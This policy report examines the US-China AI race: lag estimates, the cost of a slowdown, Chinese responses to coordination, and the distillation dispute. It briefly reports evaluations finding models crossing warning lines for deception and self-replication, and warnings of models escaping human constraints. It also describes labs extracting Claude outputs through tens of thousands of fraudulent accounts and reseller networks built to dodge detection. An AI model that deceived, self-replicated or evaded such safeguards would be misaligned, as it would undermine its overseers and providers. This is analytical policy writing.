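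Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance could make labs safer, but the teams in their older model could not react to what they learned. It is more realistic to assume that labs watch and react to each other, so the case for disclosing internal capabilities seems stronger than that model suggests.

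Researchers disagree about whether a big enough danger would stop an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals that race however large the catastrophe is, because coming second is so bad for them that waiting loses its value. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Neither paper can show which case the United States and China are in, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk or of the benefit of winning.

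### How far behind are Chinese labs?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI has the longest record, and every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 has been American. Other estimates appear in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, and an NDTV report on figures from Britain's AI Security Institute.

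| Source | Months behind | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese models since 2023, by public release |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Leading Chinese open-weight models |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | Scores across dozens of tests |
| Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 | Range given by researchers, October 2026 |
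| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7, or about 9 with unreleased models | Public estimates, plus the author's allowance for models held back |

Part of the disagreement is about unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, said in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

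As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all of these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. They don't measure how long Chinese labs would need to reach today's American level, which depends on their chips, talent and methods. That time matters more for a slowdown, but it has to be forecast, so it is much less certain.

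ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis estimates that Chinese labs, now about 6 to 7 months behind American labs, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The calculation starts with figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that unauthorised distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months.

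The analysis calls the wider effect "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Besides using distillation, a lab that is a few months behind can copy efficiency gains that others have proved, buy training data and practice tasks once they get cheaper, read about promising techniques, or use stolen secrets.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft separately reached a similar estimate, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. But the evidence for all these estimates is thin. The Institute for Progress based its figure partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1. In one, Hindustan Times reports, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. That shows distillation can work very well, but not how many months a lab saves by training a flagship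 model on a foreign competitor's answers.

Chinese labs might also adapt. They have talented researchers and a record of getting more from fewer chips, and some researchers already doubt that they should rely on American models. But ChinaTalk argues that labs with more computing power can run more experiments, so they are at least as likely to find better methods. That's probably right over a year or two, but it's less convincing for a long slowdown, which would give Chinese labs more time and a stronger reason to do their own research.

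The gap between American and Chinese labs may widen in 2027 whatever the American labs decide. In November, the American government restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* estimates that rented power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was late and could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could reach nine months.

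ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, by the end of 2028, each 10% of China's rented supply that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month. The biggest uncertainty is how much the rule will stop, since middlemen already get around existing controls and the rule exempts recommendation systems. A delay in computing power also doesn't translate directly into a delay in capability, because Chinese labs can still learn from American models.

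### What a slowdown would cost

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei's September essay, which argues that if democracies slow down alone, their pacing "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over China. If American labs progressed at half speed while Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the Chinese labs would close a seven-month gap in 14 months. By then, the slowdown would have given safety researchers seven extra months, less than the year or two Amodei wants, even if American labs kept none of their lead in reserve.

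ChinaTalk argues that this estimate is too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would also slow down if they had less American work to follow. It considers two kinds of slowdown.

One kind of slowdown restricts what labs may use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose a chunk of their lead under such limits, but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Losing a large share of computing power therefore slows progress less than it might seem to. As a rough estimate from the Institute for Progress figures, if a 16-fold advantage in computing power (four doublings) is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A rule that halved American labs' computing power would then set them back about three months. Cutting it to a quarter would set them back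 six and a half, or nearly the whole lead on most estimates, though Chinese labs would also have less American progress to follow.

That arithmetic assumes computing power matters in the same way at every level, which may not be true. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more computing power lets a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage compounds over time. If that is right, giving up half would eventually set a lab back by more than three months.

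It is even harder to estimate how much ground American labs would lose by limiting automated research. If AI can speed up AI research several times over, a Chinese lab that used it freely might gain quickly on American labs that didn't. It would still need enough chips to run the experiments. But according to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs are closest to American ones in programming by AI agents, the skill automated research needs most. This is the most serious weakness in the case for American labs slowing down alone, because the restriction that would do most for safety could also lose them the most ground.

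In the other kind of slowdown, labs test finished models for longer before releasing them. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American labs delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese labs then have nothing new to learn from during the delay, so the true gap may stay about the same or even grow. *America First*, an August 2026 essay, suggested something similar about open-weight models from the rest of the world, but called the idea speculation.

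This works only if Chinese labs learn mainly from released models. Epoch AI describes other routes, including gossip, researchers who change jobs, and public information about what a leading lab has done. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to help others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months. A long delay would also make stolen weights more valuable, since the thief would have a model that nobody could yet buy.

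The effect of a slowdown also depends on how well American labs can defend against distillation. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to be enough. ChinaTalk adds that a lab can hide a model's reasoning but not the edits it makes and the commands it runs on a customer's computer. If the defences work, American labs will have a bigger lead and so more room to slow down, but delaying releases will do less to hold back Chinese labs, because they will be learning less from the released models anyway.

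Release delays could also be hard to sustain politically. The public sees only released models, so Chinese labs would seem to catch up even if the actual gap hadn't changed. American customers would have to keep using older models. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose some revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

Many safety rules would hardly slow a lab. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists typical demands, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can hack infrastructure, and calls them relatively cheap. Competition with China is a weak argument against rules like these, though a much stronger one against a cap on computing power.

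### Lead first, or include China from the start?

Among people who accept that the lead limits how far American labs can slow down alone, some want to make the lead bigger and negotiate from strength, while others want China involved in writing the rules from the beginning.

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies should tighten export controls and stop distillation, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It warns that if the two countries were nearly level, labs would rush out models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate. Anthropic supports talking to Chinese experts about safety now, but thinks the talks will go best while America is well ahead. It also argues that who leads matters, because if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Beijing would have had first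 use of a system that finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

The race model supports part of this argument, because a leader with a bigger lead can choose more safety. But the level of safety depends on the lead divided by enmity. If export controls doubled both, taking the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would still choose a safety level of 0.4. For the strategy to work, the controls must weaken Chinese labs faster than they antagonise them, and nobody has shown that they do.

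A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be as far as possible, which would make slowing down unacceptable at any point. She thinks much of the anxiety about China comes from advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Sacks, the Trump adviser, reasons in a way that rules out even a short slowdown. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

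Anthropic's target may also be out of reach. The think tank CSIS called it unrealistic to expect a lead of more than a year or two (Lim, 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*), so the target is close to the most that CSIS thought possible. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding its beliefs about China like religious doctrine and ignoring evidence against them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, although that doesn't make its argument wrong.

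Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) makes the best case for including China early. It responds to Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed mandatory testing at home and, in Ryan's account, a coalition of democracies abroad that would share chips and keep them from adversaries. Ryan argues that any serious system needs inspectors who can see the places where the risks are, including those outside the coalition, and rules that countries are more likely to obey because they helped to write them. He argues that a coalition can't provide either. The nuclear age produced alliances, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections, which were designed for rivals as well as friends.

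*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports cooperation by arguing that racing to build human-level AI isn't in a country's interest, even if that country cares only about itself. If that's right, neither government would need to be generous to join an inclusive agreement.

Ryan himself raises the strongest objection, that inspection may not work. Countries spent a decade negotiating a way to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. AI may be just as hard to inspect, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile. Ryan answers that if verification is difficult, countries should start designing it early. That's a good reason to begin talks, but not to limit American labs before anyone can check the Chinese ones. His nuclear example also supports the other side a little, because under the Non-Proliferation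 Treaty five countries kept their weapons while the other members agreed not to acquire any.

The two strategies conflict more over chip controls, and when to relax them, than over whether to hold talks. Anthropic already favours safety talks with Chinese experts, and Ryan calls coordination among democracies a beginning. But an American government can't easily ask Beijing to help write the rules while cutting off Chinese labs' computing power, and relaxing the controls first would give up some of its bargaining power.

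Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the leading Western level. If it can, American bargaining power will start to shrink. An American government that wanted to trade its lead for an agreement would therefore do better to start negotiating in 2027, when export controls are likely to hurt China most, than to wait for a larger lead that it may never have.

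## How have Chinese labs and officials answered calls to coordinate?

Chinese officials, newspapers and advisers mostly rejected the American labs' calls to slow AI development, and Chinese labs kept releasing models. But on September 14, 2026, the day Beijing criticised those calls, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warns about recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Chinese critics object mainly to who proposed the slowdown and on what terms, and much less to the idea that people could lose control of AI.

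How much a Chinese response commits the government depends on who gives it. Ministries state policy. State newspapers argue the government's side more bluntly, without committing it to anything. Academic advisers can influence policy but can't make promises for the government. The labs choose what to build within limits the state sets.

### The government and its newspapers

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interests, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. He was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Guo didn't say whether China would accept a limit on AI development.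 No government had offered him one, since Trump had dismissed the idea a day earlier by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

Some reports make the government sound more hostile to Amodei's essay than it was. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wants technological hegemony. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) attributes almost the same words to the ministry on September 9, three days before Amodei published, in reply to American accusations about distillation. The ministry was probably not talking about the essay. The weekend Amodei published, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries invoke national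 security to keep advanced technology from others. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, which relays *The Washington Post*, links this to the slowdown proposal, though the passage it quotes is about restrictions on technology.

State newspapers went much further. In an editorial, *China Daily* called the labs' proposals a "coordinated play" to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies in Washington and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," the newspaper added. *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

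The complaint about exclusion is partly right, because Amodei's plan would start with democratic countries. But the plan's last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's, as *Global Times* acknowledged a few days later. *China Daily* also left some room for a deal, saying the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone" and calling their planned safety talks an opportunity.

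### What the advisers would accept

Advisers gave the most useful answers, because some said which rules they would support. On December 2, two days after Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published their second round of proposals, several senior Chinese experts discussed the proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organised the forum, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

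Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes him as saying, "Development is paramount." He thought regulators shouldn't hold back the whole field over any single worry, but he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

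Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with steady innovation, and he wanted the law to require AI developers to report incidents. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who moderated the session, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. He warned that labs may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it.

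Gao's exception might cover much of what Amodei wants to slow down, because an AI that does most of the work of designing its successor could easily end up with capabilities or goals that its developers didn't plan. Xue's warning makes a rule against such systems harder to apply. If a lab can't tell beforehand which model will exceed its limits, regulators would have to restrict models that only might, and Gao would have to decide how much doubt justifies holding one back.

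Regulating AI like aviation would also sometimes mean ordering a pause, which goes further than Gong suggested. Aviation regulators ground whole types of aircraft when they suspect a dangerous fault, and in March 2019 China was among the first countries to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What the labs have said and done

The labs have said less. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected the call to slow down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. His opinion isn't company policy, though many of his colleagues may well share it.

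News reports have treated the labs' model releases as their real answer to calls to coordinate. Nikkei counted 16 new models in September from ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. The count includes image and speech models but excludes modified versions of other companies' models, according to *不聽美企喊放慢*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

That number is weak evidence of how the labs reacted. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on September 10, two days before Amodei's essay, and the models released later that month must have been in training well before the essay appeared. Several were small, cheap models rather than attempts to push the frontier. Releases had also been speeding up all year. By another count, China's eight main developers released two language models in the first quarter, 17 in the second and 20 in the third, while American companies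 released 59 over the same nine months.

Alibaba's plans are a better sign of how Chinese labs are answering these calls. On September 22, ten days after the essay, the company said it would develop Qwen models with five to ten trillion parameters, up from about 2.4 trillion in its August flagship.

### Do the Chinese objections hold up?

Amodei gave Chinese readers good reasons to distrust him. In his essay calling for a slowdown, he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator whom Stan quotes, fairly described the plan when he complained that Amodei wanted to restrict China immediately and get its cooperation eventually.

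The suspicion that Anthropic has a financial motive is less convincing. *Global Times* noted that the essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and one analyst suggested that a slowdown would make weaker sales look responsible. But Anthropic had already called in June for a global way to pause. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that "no company will actually slow down", but OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported pausing some work, if only for weeks.

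The objection about chips depends on what kind of limit the two sides choose. Freezing every lab's computing power at today's level would make permanent an American advantage that export controls helped create. A common ceiling well above what Chinese labs have now would restrict American labs first and let Chinese labs catch up. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably refuse the freeze and still accept the ceiling.

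Publishing model weights matters more to Chinese labs than to most of their American competitors. With fewer chips and less money, Chinese developers turned to open models while American labs sold subscriptions, according to Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială*, which relays CNN. Customers like that they can run open models on their own servers and keep their data there. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to the platform's spring report, cited by *Global Times*.

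The DeepSeek engineer had a point about openness, but it applies to some safety rules much more than to others. A limit on training would still let labs publish weights, but open-weight developers would find it very hard to follow a rule that required them to monitor users or switch off a dangerous model. If publishing the most capable models were banned, DeepSeek and Moonshot would lose much of their appeal abroad, while OpenAI would be affected very little.

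Chinese labs also have a lot to lose commercially by stopping now. The Los Angeles Times article *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026) described five strong Chinese models in eight weeks over the summer, and reported that one complex task cost three cents with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. Moonshot recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion, and DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, according to NDTV Profit. A company that has just persuaded investors that it can catch up can't easily tell them that it will hold back.

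Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict this, since the firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. But Chinese newspapers exaggerate how close Chinese labs are to catching up. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Scores on many tests bunch near the top, so a gap of a few percent can represent months of work.

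### The distillation dispute

Distillation has probably damaged relations between American and Chinese labs more than any other issue. Labs often use the technique to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese labs using it on American models without permission.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the labs' requests harder to spot.

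The labs allegedly used Claude for several purposes. DeepSeek had it write out step-by-step reasoning for finished answers, which makes good training material. It also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that the scores could guide another model's training, and write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

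Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said other companies had seen some of the same activity. The announcement doesn't include the account records, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The accusations grew over the summer. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's wider September report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven Chinese labs. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with later ones from Lawfare, the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd and Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude*.

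| Lab | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 12.1 million in about two weeks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 28.8 million, April 22 to June 5; over 151 million, May to July |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures don't add up to a total.

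The September report also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Moonshot allegedly passed on nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period. The customers didn't know, and some of their questions contained sensitive material.

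The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios joined the dispute after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. He said that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build the model and had used restricted Nvidia chips, as The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports. Users had noticed K3 responses that identified the model as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that this happened fairly often. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model can also learn to call itself Claude from the many Claude conversations on the open web. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers said the distillation claim lacked evidence.

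On September 8, the American cyber defence agency accused six Chinese labs of distilling models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of distilling models on September 30, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

The accused companies have said little or nothing in response. Moonshot denied the accusations in July, according to Antena 3. In September, AFP approached five of the six labs. Moonshot declined to comment, and AFP's report in The Straits Times, *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, includes no reply from the others.

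The commerce ministry gave a fuller defence, calling the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral, common practice that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if America punished Chinese companies. The ministry defended distillation itself, which Anthropic hadn't called wrong, but didn't address the fake accounts or the customers' questions. The comparison with American companies is also imperfect, because anyone can download an open Chinese model and train on its answers without creating fake accounts.

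Large-scale distillation probably happened, since two competing American labs and the US government all report it, although all three would benefit from the charge being true. How much it helped is less certain, and Xataka notes that some experts don't think distillation alone can explain the speed of Chinese progress.

The dispute has made coordination harder. In April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Insider. This made the Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, a defence against Chinese labs as well. Joint testing like OpenAI and Anthropic's in 2025 would require each lab to give the other generous access to its models, and an American lab would now see such access as giving a Chinese lab a chance to distil them.

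Chinese companies have their own reasons for suspicion. Xataka reports that in March Anthropic secretly added checks to its software for Chinese time zones and links to Chinese AI companies, and removed them after a researcher found them. China's national vulnerability database later listed what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

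### Safety work in China

Chinese institutions have done their own safety work, some of it similar to that of American labs. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an evaluation of 18 models from Chinese and American developers. It covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication, deception, and AI research without human control.

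For each danger, the researchers set a yellow line, past which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, past which its development or deployment should be suspended. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication and deception, but none crossed it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

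Those models are long out of date, and their successors are far better at hacking, but the method is still relevant. A Chinese state-backed institute has described in advance the conditions under which a lab should stop, much as the Seoul commitments ask labs to do.

The government's language has moved in the same direction. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. The framework of September 14, which a standards body drafted under the guidance of China's internet regulator, says AI is tending towards recursive self-improvement. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether AI's speed and direction might exceed human control. That passage agrees with much of Amodei's diagnosis, but it doesn't limit how fast a lab can develop AI.

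In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay strongly suggests that Beijing does not dismiss loss of control as an American invention, but it may not lead to rules that labs have to follow.

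Moonshot provides the clearest example from a lab. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the company said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, The Next Web reported. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Such filtering suits open-weight models because users can train away a refusal more easily than they can teach a model something it never learned.

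But Moonshot gave up only a little capability for safety. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33 percent, and the company published the model's weights in November.

### How far can a Chinese lab act apart from the state?

The head of a Chinese lab would take a greater risk by publicly opposing the Chinese government than Amodei does by publishing an essay that annoys the White House, since Anthropic can then carry on much as before. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, several leading labs have state backing, and the government regulates what their chatbots may say. In the distillation dispute, the companies said little, and the commerce ministry made most of the public case for them. Alibaba banned Claude after a warning from a state database.

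Chinese labs still make many decisions themselves. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, seven months before a Chinese industry body announced a domestic version. Moonshot, a private company that Yang Zhilin founded about three years ago, competes with other Chinese labs for customers and investors, and it seems to have chosen its own training filter.

Anthropic's allegations contain some evidence that Chinese labs act independently of their government. According to the September report, the questions that Chinese labs forwarded to Claude included one from a person, probably in the Chinese military, about someone whom surveillance cameras had tracked across Chengdu. Other forwarded traffic contained material from a Chinese police case-management system. A government that closely supervised these labs would probably not have let them send such material to an American company. If the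 report is right, Beijing may have known that its labs were distilling American models, but it probably didn't know exactly how.

A Chinese lab can probably publish test results, filter its training data or sign a voluntary text without asking Beijing to approve every step. It would almost certainly need approval before giving American evaluators access to an unreleased model or promising to limit its computing power. Xiao Qian, a security researcher at Tsinghua, describes a similar problem in both countries, where companies and universities have most of the expertise on frontier AI while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. She also thinks researchers need places to meet, perhaps in third countries, where they can talk without harming their employers or their chances of getting a visa.

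### Where the two sides could cooperate

Chinese experts have proposed fairly specific areas for cooperation, and several match things that American officials or lab heads have asked for.

| Area | Chinese proposals | American proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Xiao would start with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants talks to stop powerful models from reaching such groups |
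| Serious accidents | Gong wants shared definitions and a list of incidents that countries must report | The American government agreed in September to an incident channel |
| Self-improving AI | Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals | Amodei wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement |
| Testing | Xiao suggests a joint technical working group on evaluation methods | Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts |
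| Nuclear weapons | Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would extend the 2024 agreement on human control to other nuclear powers | The American government made that agreement with China |

Preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals looks like the easiest goal to agree on, because neither government wants them to have a capable hacking assistant. But according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent spoke of "halting proliferation" of powerful models, and the most direct way to do that is to stop publishing weights. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the same article, warned in advance against using AI security to justify restricting open-source models. The two sides could therefore agree to prevent misuse but quickly disagree over whether to restrict the release of weights.

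Cai also wrote that China would exchange safety reports and evaluation methods but would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that America alone had defined, a condition that would apply to almost any agreement on testing. The commerce ministry made a similar point when it asked for talks based on equality. An American lab that wanted a Chinese partner would therefore do better to write a test with it than to ask it to sign a finished standard.

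On September 3, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before their talks. The American government published its distillation advisory five days later, 16 days before Xi and Trump met in Washington. Xiao also criticised her own government for never saying publicly what it wanted from the talks.

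## Can labs in Russia, Iran and North Korea be brought in?

Labs in Russia, Iran and North Korea are too far behind to affect how fast frontier AI develops, so American and Chinese labs could agree on a limit without them for now. But hackers, fraudsters and propagandists linked to all three governments already use AI, mostly models from American and Chinese companies. The main problem is therefore which models people in these countries can get and how they use them.

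### Russia

Sber, Russia's state-controlled bank, is the most serious developer in the three countries. On November 26, 2026, it unveiled GigaChat 4, which can work on a task by itself for several hours. Sber (2026) acknowledged that the leading foreign models could already do this. It published the model under a licence that lets anyone change it or sell products based on it.

In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 4 tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on general tasks, at 87 points each, and beat Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in Russian conversation, 86 to 82. But the comparison in ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* includes no American model and omits Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. If Sber's scores are right, GigaChat 4 is close to several good Chinese models, which are months behind the best American ones.

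Sber appears to depend less on foreign models than other Russian developers do. When it released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July, Sber said its own team had designed the model's architecture. Yandex has said it started training YandexGPT 5 Pro, its flagship of early 2025, from the weights of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. T-Bank, another Russian developer, also built its T-Pro 2.0 on Qwen.

There is no reliable public count of Russia's AI chips. Sanctions block direct purchases from Nvidia, but middlemen get some chips through. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia in about five months. Servers of that type normally hold eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained almost 9,000. That is many more than the 1,000 or so that South Korea planned to give its three national teams, but few compared with what the largest American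 labs have.

### Iran

Iran's developers are mainly universities, start-ups and a government-backed national platform at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The platform, unveiled in early 2025, offers 50 to 60 organisations computing power and language models, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران*. By September 2025, its developers had built more than 20 models focused on Persian and specialist data.

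Iran planned to raise the platform's capacity to 400 petaflops (400 quadrillion calculations a second) by 2026, roughly what 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at the precision labs often use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, a realistic rate for a training run, the platform would need about two years to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But it would have more than enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models.

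War then interrupted the plan. The final version of the platform was due in March 2026, according to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, an official Iranian account. American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began on February 28, and in April an attack damaged the building at Sharif that housed the platform's data centre. In June, Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped* reported that the core software had survived and that officials wanted to use private companies' computers to restore the service. It is unclear how much of the platform now works.

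*MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025), the best public test of Iranian models, tested 41 models in Persian on subjects such as law, grammar, science and common sense. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 72.6 percent, while Hormoz-8B, the best of the five models tuned for Persian, averaged 50.5. Dorna2, built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, scored 47.7, slightly below the Llama model it started from. Some of the researchers work at the Iranian company that makes Dorna, so they had no obvious reason to bias the test against it.

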